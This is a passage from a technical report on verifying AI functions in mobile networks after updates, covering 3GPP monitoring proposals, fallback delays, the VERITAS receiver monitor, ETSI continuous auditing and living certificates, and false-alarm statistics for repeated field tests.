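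These figures assume that the tests measure accuracy perfectly. A test with a 5% error rate will sometimes approve an update that is worse than the rule allows. If a manufacturer submits 20 such updates over a phone's lifetime and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%, the same as for 20 attempts at the beam predictor's test. Reducing that chance to 5% would require an error rate of about 0.26% per test. The test for a one-point drop would then need roughly 80% more cases to accept sound updates as often. If the rule compares each version only with its predecessor, a mistaken approval also lowers the standard for every later update.

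Feng, Emerson and Simon (2021) studied this problem in *Approval Policies for Modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They called it "bio-creep", a term from drug trials. If each new drug only has to be almost as good as the previous one, a long series of approvals can end with a drug that is hardly better than no treatment. They simulated manufacturers that repeatedly proposed changes to an algorithm, and automatic policies for approving those changes. Accuracy regularly crept downwards under simple policies with no guaranteed error rate, such as testing each change against the latest approved version in the same way every time.

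They then tested two policies with guarantees, one that limits the expected number of bad approvals and another that limits their share of all approvals. The policies draw on three statistical methods. In alpha-investing, each test uses up some of the permitted risk of error, and successful tests restore part of it. Group-sequential testing lets the tester look at the data several times as they arrive without raising the overall risk of error. Gate-keeping puts comparisons in a fixed order, and a candidate must pass each one before attempting the next. In the simulations, both policies controlled bio-creep without greatly reducing the approval of good changes.

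The guarantees assume that the population and the source of the data stay constant, which is often untrue of mobile networks. If traffic becomes harder to predict, a new version may score below its predecessor's old result even though it is the better model. Testers can compare the versions fairly by running the original, the best approved version and the candidate on the same recent data. They would have to keep the old versions working for years, including on new chips, and collect fresh correct answers for each comparison.

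## Monitoring the updated function in the live network

Post-activation monitoring measures an AI function's performance while people are using it. Unlike a test before activation, it can detect a decline that starts afterwards, and it uses real traffic, buildings and base stations instead of imitations.

### Why several companies prefer monitoring

When a phone's model changes, 3GPP's August 2025 draft allows a test before activation, monitoring, or both. For drift, the draft treats monitoring as necessary because there may be no new version to test. Networks will need monitoring anyway, which is a good reason to use it for updates too.

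CAICT, OPPO, Huawei, Qualcomm and the operator China Mobile (CMCC) want to give monitoring priority. One argument for this is that laboratory tests cannot cover all field conditions. RAN4's guidelines do not allow network conditions to change during a test. In the field, a phone on a train may pass from one manufacturer's base station to another's within a minute, and monitoring covers such transitions automatically.

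RAN4 had decided on at least one test per phone capability. According to 3GPP's *Topic summary for [116][132]NR_AIML_air_part2* (2025), CMCC pointed out that the list of AI features contains many groups, each with several components. If "capability" means a whole group, CMCC wanted more than one test for it. With ten groups of four components, for example, testing every component would take 40 tests instead of 10, and a rule that required them before each update would mean repeating all 40 every time. Monitoring collects evidence from phones in use instead.

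Apple wanted both tests before activation and monitoring afterwards. It agreed that the tests can be slow, costly and impractical for frequent updates. It considered monitoring easier to scale but warned of false alarms, extra signalling and late detection.

### The mechanism in Release 19

In Release 19, the network is in charge of monitoring even when the model is in the phone. The general description of the 5G radio system from 3GPP assigns both the start of monitoring and the decisions that follow to the base station. For a beam predictor, the process works roughly like this:

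1. The phone reports that it can use beam prediction under the current network settings, and the function starts.
2. The base station tells the phone which beams to measure for monitoring and what to report.
3. The phone measures those beams. It sends either the measurements or a score that it has calculated by comparing them with its predictions.
4. The base station uses the result to decide whether to keep the function, switch to another or deactivate it.

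If the model is in the base station, the base station calculates the score itself. The phone at most supplies measurements, and the base station does not send its decision to the phone.

The result depends on how the network scores the predictor. Suppose a phone compares its model's ranking with a full set of measurements:

| Rank | Model's prediction | Measured order and signal power |
|---|---|---|
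| 1 | Beam 12 | Beam 7, −80 dBm |
| 2 | Beam 7 | Beam 12, −81 dBm |
| 3 | Beam 5 | Beam 3, −84 dBm |
| 4 | Beam 3 | Beam 20, −90 dBm |

This case is a miss under *Top-1 accuracy*, which counts only the model's first choice, but a success under *Top-K accuracy*, which counts the first *K* choices, if *K* is 2 or more. Under another measure in the 2025 draft, a prediction is correct if the best suggested beam is within a set margin of the strongest beam. Beam 12 is only 1 decibel weaker than beam 7, so it would pass with a margin of 3 decibels even if the base station tried no other beam. A network that monitored only Top-1 accuracy might switch off a model whose mistakes hardly affect users.

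For the score over time, Xiaomi proposed a simple ratio, which the moderator recommended in August 2025:

accuracy = *N*ₚ / *N*

*N* is the number of recent occasions that the network evaluates, and *N*ₚ is the number on which the prediction was accurate. In Xiaomi's version, a prediction is accurate if at least one of the model's top *K* beams is among the *M* strongest. The network sets *K*, *M* and *N*, and large values of *K* and *M* can make the score almost meaningless. With 32 beams, random guesses would succeed 4/32 = 12.5% of the time if *K* = 4 and *M* = 1, but about 43% of the time if *K* = *M* = 4. In the second case, an accuracy of 60% would be only about 17 percentage points better than chance.

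The number of occasions, *N*, also affects how quickly the network can react. A formula from vivo sets the monitoring period at *N* times the interval between the relevant signals, so 50 occasions at 160-millisecond intervals would take 8 seconds. A smaller *N* shortens the period but makes the result less reliable.

Monitoring also requires some of the measurements that prediction is supposed to save. The phone in the earlier example measures eight of 32 beams. If it measures all 32 on one occasion in 20, it measures 9.2 beams on average, or 15% more than without monitoring. If it measures all 32 every second time, the average rises to 20, which halves the saving.

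Channel prediction can be compared directly with the older method. vivo wanted RAN4 to consider monitoring two similarity scores, both measured against the true channel. Score A is for the model's prediction, and score B is for the phone's latest measurement, which is slightly out of date. If A is 0.91 and B is 0.84, the prediction is more accurate. If an update lowers A to 0.80, the network would do better to use the old measurement. For a phone lying on a table, B may be close to 1, so even an excellent predictor can improve on it only slightly.

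When the phone calculates its own score, the network depends on that calculation. Nokia therefore wanted accuracy requirements for the reported scores, with tests at least under static radio conditions. A laboratory could run these tests before sale, and the results would remain valid after retraining if the code that calculates the score stayed the same. The tests would not cover the network's decision to switch or deactivate a function, so an operator could receive accurate scores and still react too late. Another participant, NTU, suggested checking that performance improves after such a decision, but the moderator thought this was outside RAN4's scope because it would test the equipment that makes the decision.

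### RAN4's decision and the debate since

RAN4 gave monitoring priority in 2025 before it had established that monitoring could be reliable. The August draft records the priority and then states that "reliable and testable monitoring procedures can be established for all cases", which presents an open task as a finding. Other papers for the same meeting do not support this claim. Ericsson, one of the 21 organisations behind the draft, wrote separately that it was not yet obvious whether monitoring could usefully identify the behaviour of individual models or work across different manufacturers' equipment. Companies were also still discussing how to define the accuracy and delay of monitoring reports. The priority is therefore better evidence of what RAN4 wanted to work on first than of what monitoring can do.

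A 3GPP draft from November 2025 included a note that Release 19 did not yet include functionality testing based on monitoring, but RAN4 dropped the note from the agreed table. Release 19 lets a network monitor a function and switch it off, as described above, but it does not define a test that an updated function must pass in the field.

Three months later, the companies disagreed about how general the solution should be. According to 3GPP's February 2026 summary, CMCC wanted to study whether one monitoring procedure could serve all AI functions, while Samsung preferred to decide case by case. Nokia wanted to develop the procedure with RAN2, the group responsible for much of the signalling. Ericsson asked for a separate study of each use, including whether phones with and without AI report consistent measurements. Huawei, vivo and Nokia saw no interoperability problem for one-sided models.

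An early draft of that meeting's conclusions, 3GPP's *WF on [118][107] 6G AI* (2026), contains no decision on post-sale checks. The only general agreement it records is on a template for describing proposed uses of AI.

By May 2026, part of the 6G work had moved to the more basic question of whether AI can predict a phone's radio measurements well enough to be useful. 3GPP's *Topic summary for [119][107-B] 6G AI (part II)* (2026) records an agreement to limit one study to feasibility, taking account of delay, accuracy and complexity. In 3GPP's *WF on 6G AI RRM* (2026), a draft from the same meeting, companies start with one type of reference signal and leave possible effects on lifecycle management for later. Monitoring in 6G therefore has influential supporters but no agreed procedure for judging an update.

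### What fallback costs

If monitoring shows that a function is performing badly, the network can fall back on a conventional method. For beam prediction, the phone goes back to measuring the beams instead of predicting the best one. Such a method will exist because 6G is required to be able to operate without AI, but it may not be ready immediately. If a base station has stopped sending test signals on most beams to save capacity, it must first resume them. Sending signals on all 32 beams would take 80 milliseconds at a rate of eight beams every 20 milliseconds.

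RAN4 has paid less attention to this delay than to the time needed to start an AI function. The meeting that prioritised monitoring postponed discussion of switching and fallback delays. In August 2025 vivo, Xiaomi, Nokia, OPPO, Huawei and Qualcomm opposed or gave low priority to a limit on deactivation time. Xiaomi argued that such a limit had little practical value unless RAN4 also considered switching or fallback. Apple proposed measuring fallback from the event that triggers it to the first valid conventional report, which a tester can observe without access to the phone's software. It also suggested delay classes, with beam changes in the most urgent one.

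How much users lose depends on how bad the AI function has become. Suppose a poor beam halves a phone's data rate from 200 to 100 megabits per second. If monitoring takes 8 seconds and fallback another 0.1, the user loses 810 megabits, or about 100 megabytes. Fallback accounts for only 10 of those megabits, so faster detection would help far more than faster fallback. But if the beam is so poor that the connection fails, the problem is obvious immediately and the fallback delay matters more. A voice call that sends a packet every 20 milliseconds would lose five packets during a 100-millisecond fallback.

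A network can also fall back too readily. OPPO wanted monitoring and decisions to be stable enough that random effects would not dominate them. For instance, a network might deactivate a beam predictor when its accuracy drops below 80% and reactivate it only above 88%, so that small fluctuations in accuracy do not keep turning it on and off. However, to find out whether accuracy has recovered, the phone has to keep running the model in shadow mode, or the network has to try it on users again.

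### VERITAS: comparing an AI receiver with a conventional one

Beam monitoring needs measurements that show the correct answer. These are usually unavailable for a receiver that turns radio signals into bits, because the base station has no advance copy of what the phone will send. Apple suggested in February 2026 that models could report a confidence level for their predictions. *VERITAS* (Soltani, Löhning and Chowdhury, 2025) develops a related idea for AI receivers in base stations, comparing the confidence of an AI receiver with that of a conventional receiver processing the same signal.

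They first looked for conditions in which the AI receiver, DeepRx, made more errors than the conventional one. This happened when DeepRx had trained on easier conditions than it was tested on. After training only on channels with a direct line of sight, it did worse than the conventional receiver on channels without one. After training on transmitters moving at up to 2 metres per second, it did worse at 4 metres per second and above. DeepRx kept its advantage in the reverse experiments, where it trained on the harder conditions.

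VERITAS looks for such losses in two stages. A neural network called the Monitor runs all the time and examines pilots, the known signals that a transmitter sends to help the receiver. It compares each 30-millisecond sample with clusters of samples from the training data and raises an alert if the sample falls outside them. The alert starts the conventional receiver alongside DeepRx. For each bit, both receivers calculate the probability that it is a 1, and VERITAS counts the bits with probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 as uncertain. If DeepRx has more uncertain bits than the conventional receiver, VERITAS starts retraining it.

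In one test at 20 metres per second, DeepRx was uncertain about 680,000 of 4.5 million bits, while the conventional receiver was uncertain about only 6,000. DeepRx also made more errors. VERITAS can make the comparison on a single 10-millisecond radio frame of 36,000 bits.

The Monitor detected 99% of changes in the type of channel and 97% of changes in speed. It was worse at detecting changes in delay spread, a measure of how far apart in time a signal's echoes arrive. The detection rate for these is 78% in the abstract but 69% in the conclusion. This may be because the rate was 78% for a spread of 400 nanoseconds and 61% for 200, which average about 69%. At the setting that produced these rates, the Monitor also raised false alerts on about 20% of samples with familiar delay spreads. A stricter setting reduced false alerts to between 4% and 6%, but detection fell to 60% and 38% respectively.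 The more sensitive setting may be the better choice, since a false alert only starts the comparison with the conventional receiver, which needs little computing power.

Decisions about retraining were correct for 86% of frames in the tests of channel type, 93.3% in those of speed and 94.8% in those of delay spread. These averages include many familiar conditions in which DeepRx was working well. Accuracy was only 77 to 78% for channels without a line of sight and 75% at 20 metres per second. Most mistakes occurred where the two receivers had similar error rates, so the wrong choice made less difference. But at one noise level, every decision at 20 metres per second was wrong, so collecting more frames would not have helped.

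All these results come from simulations with standard channel models, and each test changed only one property of the channel. Soltani and colleagues calculate that 150 seconds of constant monitoring require as much computation as one short retraining. VERITAS therefore saves computation only compared with retraining more often than once every 150 seconds, although it can also avoid collecting training signals with known bits.

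VERITAS is designed to detect changes in the radio channel, so it detects drift better than bad updates. If a manufacturer installs a badly retrained receiver while the channel stays the same, the pilots still look familiar and nothing triggers an alert from the Monitor. An operator could fix this by starting the comparison after every update. Even then, the comparison could miss a receiver that had become both wrong and confident. After retraining DeepRx for a new channel, the operator also has to retrain the Monitor.

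### Validation windows

In August 2025, the Korea Testing Laboratory proposed a short validation window with detailed measurements after an update, followed by routine monitoring with brief, infrequent reports. This would put most of the measuring effort into the period when a new model is least familiar.

The network needs a signal for the start of the validation window, because an identifier shows which model a phone has but not when that model's predictions took effect. The laboratory therefore proposed an "effective-from" message from the phone, which should arrive no later than the first result from the updated model. Each result would count towards the version in effect when the model made the prediction. If an update takes effect at noon, a report on a prediction made just before noon would count towards the old version even if it arrives after noon. A handover to another cell would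 not change this. If the message never arrives, there is no validation window and routine monitoring continues.

For channel prediction, the laboratory proposed in February 2026 to link each window to a single model and configuration. Suppose a beam predictor gets 180 of 200 predictions right before an update and 140 of 200 afterwards. A window that mixed the two would show 80% accuracy, which might be acceptable, even though the new version reaches only 70%. A change in the number of beams during a window would cause a similar problem, so the network would have to start a new one. Separate windows do not rule out other causes of a decline, such as an unusually crowded cell.

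The laboratory's proposals differ by function. For channel compression, it wanted criteria for channel-report quality and network performance, and conditions for returning to an earlier version or a conventional method. For correcting power-amplifier distortion, it wanted phones to report conditions such as transmission power and antenna mode with the results. For beam management, the validation window would come before the new behaviour takes effect, which makes it closer to a pre-activation test. The moderator recommended postponing these function-specific proposals, so validation windows are still only one organisation's proposal.

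In the August version, a setting would suppress lifecycle actions during the window so that the network could assess the update undisturbed. If those actions include fallback, a bad model would keep running until the window ended, which could harm users. A network could avoid this by suppressing only responses to small losses and still deactivating a function immediately if connections began to fail.

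### Harm before the alarm

The main objection to monitoring is that a bad update harms users before anyone notices it. Apple made a similar point when it argued for both testing before activation and monitoring afterwards. In its view, tests guard against immediate, catastrophic failures, while monitoring guards against gradual or unforeseen ones.

A limited rollout reduces the harm from a faulty update but doesn't eliminate it. If a manufacturer sends a faulty update to a million phones and needs six hours to discover and withdraw it, users spend 6 million phone-hours with the faulty model. Starting with 1% of the phones would reduce this to 60,000 phone-hours if detection took just as long. But a smaller group can also slow detection. If the fault appears only in vehicles and one phone in 50 is in a vehicle at any time, only about 200 of the first 10,000 phones would be producing useful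 evidence. The manufacturer would do better to choose phones from varied places and conditions than to take the first 1% to connect.

After an alarm, rolling back to the previous version can be better than falling back to the conventional method, because users keep the benefits of AI. Rollback works if the update caused the problem and the phone still has the old version. If a new building caused the problem, the old model may perform just as badly, and the conventional method is safer. For two-sided models, the base station must also still have a decoder that works with the old encoder.

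These measures make monitoring a reasonable main check for many updates to beam or channel prediction, where a failure usually slows some users' connections for a short time. They are less adequate for a controller that can switch off dozens of cells at once, because rollback cannot restore calls that have already been cut off. Such a controller needs emulation or a guard before it takes control.

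## Continuous audits and certificates that can be withdrawn

Under Release 19, the base station uses monitoring to decide whether to keep an AI function, replace it or switch it off. This decision does not affect the phone's GCF certificate, which has no expiry date. Even if every base station in a country switched off a phone's beam predictor after a bad update, the certificate would not change.

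Continuous auditing would use monitoring data to update a system's formal conformity status. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, a page from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, gives the usual interval between audits as six to twelve months. A manufacturer that retrained a model every week could release 25 to 50 versions in that time. Two of the institute's researchers, Knoblauch and Großmann, described an early form of their continuous auditing method in 2023. The method is now a technical specification, ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026). ETSI's committee on testing methods, not 3GPP, produced the specification, which covers AI systems of every kind.

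### From requirements to measurements

The provider begins by collecting every requirement that applies to the system from laws, standards, contracts and company policies, a step called scoping. If requirements conflict, binding law comes first, followed by harmonised standards (which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request to give a law technical detail), then industry practice and internal policy. ETSI calls the resulting document the conformity specification.

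The next phase, operationalization, translates these requirements into something software can check. For a beam predictor, one chain of entries might be:

- Quality dimension: accuracy.
- Risk: the phone suggests poor beams and users lose speed.
- Requirement: the best beam is usually among the phone's four suggestions.
- Metric: the share of cases in which this happens, with a threshold of 90%.
- Measurement: a comparison with full measurements of all 32 beams.

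The provider must justify each threshold by the system's intended use, set how often to check it and document how uncertain the measurements are. All the entries go into one machine-readable file, which also configures the assessment software.

Files from different companies can refer to each other. In channel compression, the phone maker's file could query the current status of the base station maker's decoder, so the phone maker would learn quickly if the decoder lost its status. But each company attests only to its own component, so two valid statuses would not show that the encoder and decoder work well together. Showing that would require a separate metric for the pair.

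### The assessment cycle

Once the file is ready, the software repeats four steps:

1. It gathers evidence, such as log files, model weights, data samples and test results.
2. It compares the measurements with the thresholds and records any deviation as a finding.
3. It produces a report that links each result to a requirement and to the evidence, and updates the status to compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant.
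4. The provider corrects any fault, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

Some cycles follow a schedule or a planned system update. Others start after an event such as significant drift, a loss of performance or a security anomaly. A cycle also runs every time the provider deploys a new model, and ETSI's examples include new versions of an existing model. Fine-tuning is therefore not exempt, unlike under the CATT and Qualcomm proposal.

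However, ETSI does not require the provider to wait for the result before users receive the new version. A provider that wants a test before activation has to add one. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes software suitable for this, which can be set to record a failure, send a warning or halt the process when a measurement misses its threshold.

### The living certificate

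ETSI offers three paths from the report to a status. In self-assessment, the provider reviews its own report and records the status. In third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and evidence and reaches its own conclusion. In certification, an accredited body audits a report from either of the other paths, so a certificate can be based on a self-assessment.

If the certification body's software can read the evidence as it arrives, it can automatically renew, change or revoke the certificate, which ETSI calls a "living certificate". A mobile operator could then look up whether a phone's beam predictor conforms today, instead of relying on the date of a laboratory test. The provider is liable for supplying the evidence and for its integrity, and the certification body is liable for applying the rules correctly and impartially.

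*Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) describes the output as "a continuously valid declaration of conformity", but a declaration is only as current as its latest measurement. If the software checks a metric on Mondays, a fault that begins on Tuesday can go unnoticed for six days.

A certification scheme must also settle what happens when evidence stops arriving. If the certificate stayed valid, a provider could protect it by cutting off evidence from a failing system. Short-lived certificates would prevent this because they would lapse without new evidence. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers developers of the most advanced AI models, recommends either short-lived certificates or "live certification", in which a material change triggers a warning flag or a downgrade until someone has reviewed it. This intermediate step would suit phones, since millions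 of them could otherwise lose their certificates overnight because of a false alarm.

### ETSI's example: drift in demand forecasts

An annex to the specification follows an invented company, ACME Retail Analytics, whose model forecasts an online shop's sales for the coming week. If customers change their habits, the forecasts may become inaccurate and leave the shop with too much or too little stock. The company's record looks like this:

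| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Conformity specification | Monitor drift that affects prediction quality, based on Articles 9 and 15 of the AI Act |
| Quality dimensions | Robustness and accuracy |
| Requirement | Detect and address significant drift; check daily and at every deployment |
| Metric and threshold | Population Stability Index of at most 0.20 |
| Measurement | Compare training data with recent data; keep the evidence for 365 days |
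| Result, 1–7 August 2025 | 0.27, fail |
| Status | Non-conformant (temporary) |
| Corrective action | By 15 August, retrain on recent data and adjust the scaling of the inputs |

The Population Stability Index (PSI) measures how far the distribution of the data has moved. The usual formula sorts the data into bins and compares each bin's share of the training data, *p*ᵢ, with its share of the recent data, *q*ᵢ:

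PSI = Σ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

Suppose half the daily sales figures in the training data were below 100 units and half above, but three quarters of the recent figures are above 100. The PSI is then 0.25 × ln(1.5) + (−0.25) × ln(0.5), or about 0.27, the value in the example. A PSI below 0.1 commonly counts as stable and one above 0.25 as major drift. ACME set its alarm at 0.20 to catch drift before it became major.

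The example also shows that a complete record can leave important questions unanswered. The report's explanation for the failure is that the index exceeded the threshold on three consecutive days, but the requirement contains no three-day rule. If a single day were enough, the status would have changed two days earlier.

A more serious gap is that the record lists accuracy as a quality dimension but has no measure of the forecasts' accuracy. Retraining on recent data makes the training data resemble current data again, so the index falls almost automatically. The status could return to conformant even if the new forecasts were worse. This is a realistic risk, since weekly retraining worsened forecasts of dropped calls in the *LEAF* study. Adding a second metric for forecast error would close the gap.

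### The same record for a retrained beam predictor

The following record is an illustration, not an example from ETSI or 3GPP. It applies ETSI's format to the beam predictor with the permitted-change plan, after a fine-tuning update:

| Entry | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| System | Beam predictor, version 7, fine-tuned from version 6 |
| Requirements | Best beam among four suggestions in at least 90% of all cases and 85% of cases in vehicles |
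| Frequency | Before activation, then weekly |
| Laboratory result | 9,140 of 10,000 cases overall and 880 of 1,000 in vehicles, pass |
| Field result, first week | 36,400 of 40,000 cases overall (91%), pass; 3,280 of 4,000 in vehicles (82%), fail |
| Evidence | Full measurements of all 32 beams in a random 1% of cases |
| Status | Partially compliant, not valid in vehicles |
| Corrective action | Use conventional beam measurement in vehicles; submit a new version within 14 days |

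Unlike ACME's record, this one measures accuracy directly. It also allows a limited response, since the function keeps its status everywhere except in vehicles.

The field result is harder to interpret than the laboratory result because real roads may be more difficult than the laboratory's standard channel models. Version 7 might score 82% in vehicles because it is worse than version 6 or because the first week's journeys were unusually demanding. The record would need separate thresholds for the laboratory and the field, or a comparison with version 6 on the same journeys. As with repeated laboratory tests, the thresholds also have to allow for the number of checks.

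### Auditing how a model reaches its decisions

A model that has learned a coincidence in its training data may give the right answers until conditions change, so a record of outputs cannot distinguish it from a model that has learned a rule. In *Can We Trust AI in 6G?*, Jiang, Huang and Wang (2026) propose an "audit-native" network that inspects a model's internal activity as well as its outputs. Their method applies to language models that make or support network decisions. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second neural network that separates that activity into features, many of which people can interpret.

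Their main example is handover between cells. In 3GPP's specifications, the "A3 event" occurs when a neighbouring cell's signal exceeds the current cell's by more than a set margin. With a margin of 4 decibels, a neighbour at −95 dBm and a current cell at −100 dBm satisfy the condition. The audit has three steps:

1. Auditors turn the condition into a short program that returns true or false. They run the model on many scenarios and look for features that are strongly active when the condition holds and weak when it does not.
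2. They remove those features and see whether the model's handover decisions get worse. For comparison, they remove the same number of features at random, and they check that other decisions suffer much less.
3. In the live network, software checks for every decision whether the relevant features are active and whether the decision follows the rule.

The first two steps take place before the network admits a model. A separate verification agent, which cannot configure the network, withholds any model whose correct answers do not depend on the protocol rules, however accurate it is. In the third step, the same agent looks for "shortcuts", where a condition holds but the model's features for it are inactive, and "routing failures", where the features are active but the decision contradicts them. In monitoring mode, the agent alerts the operator when the share of such decisions exceeds a tolerance.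 In gating mode, it blocks each one and the network uses 3GPP's conventional logic instead.

Jiang and colleagues tested the first two steps on Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, with questions based on 4G signalling logs from field tests. Fine-tuning on 500 tasks raised its accuracy on 1,000 unseen tasks from 10.0% to 59.2%. Removing all the last-layer features linked to protocol concepts lowered accuracy to 4.2%, while removing the same number of random features lowered it only to 46.8%. When the researchers removed just the 58 handover features, accuracy on handover tasks fell from 96% to 0%, and accuracy on other tasks fell by 8.5 percentage points. Removing 58 random features changed each of these accuracies by less than two percentage points.

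This is good evidence that the model's correct handover answers depend on the features the audit would read, but it doesn't show that the model is good enough to use, since the model still answered four in ten questions wrongly. The audit cannot replace an accuracy test, because between 45% and 52% of active features matched a protocol concept in all eight models, including two that answered fewer than one task in ten correctly. Jiang and colleagues have not measured how often a flagged decision in a live network would be wrong, or whether gating would be fast enough on real equipment.

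Gating could also prevent the AI from improving on the conventional rule. If a neighbouring cell is congested, a model might sensibly leave a phone where it is even though the A3 condition holds. The audit would count this as a routing failure and hand the phone over, unless its library of rules also covered congestion.

Learning updates are a particular difficulty because the list of features to watch applies to only one version of the model, so the verification agent has to repeat the first two steps after each update. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that this is resource-intensive and that there is no adequate quick test yet for whether an old list still applies. A fine-tuned model might represent the same rule with different features, so an agent with an outdated list could block good decisions. The method also cannot be used on most current network AI, because beam predictors and controllers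 that learn by trial and error are not language models.

### NICT's shared verification platform

ETSI's method assesses one system at a time. In NICT's example of the overloaded edge node, the operator's AI and the cloud company's AI could both have a valid status while the node failed. NICT therefore proposes a Verification Collaboration Platform, where companies would connect their test environments and run their systems together under agreed conditions.

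Each participant would contribute what the others cannot easily obtain:

- AI developers would supply data on how updates change performance.
- Operators would supply decision logs and test their fallback procedures.
- Cloud and power companies would describe the limits of their own systems.
- Security organisations would supply threat scenarios, and public institutions the criteria for judging results.

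The participants would compare results without revealing how their models work. For the edge node, they could replay the traffic surge and the electricity shortage together to see whether the two AI systems still chose the same node after one of them had learned something new.

NICT divides the platform's work into four areas: AI decisions, observation and evaluation, the physical networks and data centres, and the rules for cooperation and competition. It would build the platform in three phases. In the first, operators run AI alongside rule-based control for a few uses and collect comparative data, while participants begin to agree on conditions and metrics. The second phase adds comparisons between companies. In the third, operators gradually give AI more autonomy in areas the platform has verified.

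The platform addresses a problem that separate certificates cannot solve, but so far it is only a proposal. The white paper gives no test procedure or pass mark, and it lists how to repeat verification after each learning update as an open question. Frequency will be a problem, because if five companies each updated one system a month, testing every update jointly would take 60 sessions a year. Joint tests would probably have to be limited to updates that could affect other companies' systems, and someone would first have to identify those updates.

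### Who chooses what to measure

Under ETSI's method, the provider under audit leads the choice of metrics and thresholds. The provider knows the system best, but it also benefits from requirements that are easy to meet. In the conference slides *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, Knoblauch (2023) listed related weaknesses of the draft specification: translating requirements into metrics can be subjective, some aspects of quality are not measurable, and part of the assessment is still manual.

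Under the specification, a provider can leave an important risk out of the assessment by accepting it instead of reducing it. For example, a phone maker could accept the risk of poor beam predictions on trains and then report full conformity without measuring them.

Thresholds raise a similar problem. In the annex's other example, an AI assistant summarises customers' support requests and must not reveal personal data. The company allows detected personal data in up to 0.5% of outputs and log entries, partly because the detection software raises false alarms. Its own engineers decided that this risk was acceptable. A measured rate of 0.3% therefore counts as "conformant", although it could mean 300 leaks in 100,000 entries.

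*ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a framework for finding gaps in compliance with the AI Act, treats thresholds such as "better than baseline" as inadequate because they set no absolute level. A requirement that an AI function only outperform the conventional method would have the same problem.

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) points out that the AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" without defining it or explaining how to determine it. ETSI expects harmonised standards to provide more precise test methods and thresholds, but the process for developing those standards is disputed. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports a November request for the Commission to make that process more open.

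As a first safeguard, ETSI has stakeholders such as customers and regulators review and approve the metrics before the assessment starts. They then receive regular reports with links to the evidence. In third-party assessment, the outside body must also verify or formally accept the provider's choices where applicable. The 2023 version of the method included tamper-proof data collection and a separation of duties. Tamper-proof records stop a provider from altering a bad result, but they do not reveal tests that the provider never ran.

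An outside assessor can help with that if it challenges the metrics at the start. It later relies on the provider's evidence, so it may not notice what is missing. Self-assessment offers much less protection, because one company chooses the metrics, runs the tests and records the status. *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring* (Mökander, Axente and colleagues, 2021) had already called for stronger institutional safeguards where assessments rest on internal checks. ETSI cites the article but still allows self-assessment.

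Access to the evidence also depends on a stakeholder's role. ETSI assigns test protocols and audit logs to the bodies that assess conformity, and dashboards and alerts to the organisation operating the AI system. A mobile operator with only a dashboard could see that a beam predictor had passed, but not that nobody had tested it in vehicles. Operators should therefore insist on approving the metrics before they buy the equipment.

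### Which changes reopen the method

Stakeholders review the results frequently, but once they have approved the metrics and measurement methods, they have to approve them again only after "significant changes" to the AI system, its data or the conformity specification. ETSI does not define "significant changes", so the dispute over which updates are major and which are minor arises here too. It matters less than in RAN4, because even a minor update leads to a new assessment. But that assessment uses the old metrics, which may no longer cover everything important.

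Legal scholars have no ready definition of "substantial modification", and Nannini and colleagues list a workable threshold for it as a task for research. The existing criterion for general-purpose AI models is based on whether a modification uses a third of the original computing power, and they want to extend it to changes in a system's behaviour.

Changes outside the AI system can also make metrics obsolete. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) recommends reopening a cybersecurity certificate after major shifts in the threat environment, even if the product stays the same. The equivalent for a beam predictor would be a new type of antenna or frequency band in the operator's network.

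A fixed review date would avoid much of the argument about significance. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, combines continuous monitoring and event-triggered reassessment with reviews at set dates and scheduled challenges. In a challenge, someone independently retests the monitoring. For the beam predictor, a laboratory could test the audit software once a year by giving it results from a deliberately damaged model and checking that the status changed. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar check of their verification agent, using models built either to follow a protocol rule or to exploit a shortcut. A damaged model would reveal a missing metric only if the damage affected something the existing metrics ignored, so the tester should choose the damage without consulting the provider. The benefit of R-BED's approach to monitoring is still a hypothesis.

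### Legal status and reports of use

ETSI presents its method as one way to meet the AI Act's aims, though the Act does not require it. ETSI also expects that future harmonised standards will probably require continuous assessment. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to meet the corresponding requirements once the EU has listed the standard in its Official Journal, but ETSI's specification is not such a standard. Most AI in mobile networks also falls outside the Act's high-risk rules, so the method would apply to phones and base stations mainly through operators' contracts or industry certification schemes.

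Published experience is limited. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems*, Knoblauch and Shrestha (2025) tried the method on a system that answers questions about medical images, applying only part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices as a proof of concept. The software company Knogin advertises a commercial version in *ETSI CABCA AI System Quality Audit*, with weekly, monthly and quarterly assessments and extra ones after each deployment. The page names no customers and reports no results. The comparable software with the blocking mode was tested on two high-risk AI systems. In cloud computing, where providers also change their services often, *EMERALD* (2025) reports initial findings from a research project on continuous certification. None of these trials involved a mobile network or followed a certificate through a long series of learning updates.

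## Whether field data can show that an updated model no longer conforms

Monitoring and continuous audits are useful only if live measurements can reveal a bad model quickly without frequent false alarms. This is difficult because a good model can score poorly for a while by chance, and a crowded cell can lower a model's score as much as a bad update can.

### How repeated tests produce false alarms

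Suppose a network scores a beam predictor over windows of 50 predictions and switches it off whenever fewer than 40 are correct. A model with a true success rate of 90% gets fewer than 40 right by chance in about 0.9% of windows. If each window lasts 8 seconds, there are 450 windows an hour, so the network would wrongly switch off a sound model about four times an hour.

Longer records reduce the effect of luck, but testing them repeatedly as they grow makes false alarms more likely. In an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, the tester fixes the number of observations in advance, and a sound model fails 5% of the time. An engineer watching a live network might instead test after 100 observations, again after 200, and so on until a test fails. For a standard two-sided test, the overall false-alarm rate is then about 14% after five equally spaced tests, 19% after ten and 37% after a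 hundred. The rate rises more slowly than it would if each test used fresh data, which would give 40% after ten tests, but it approaches 100% if the number of tests has no limit.

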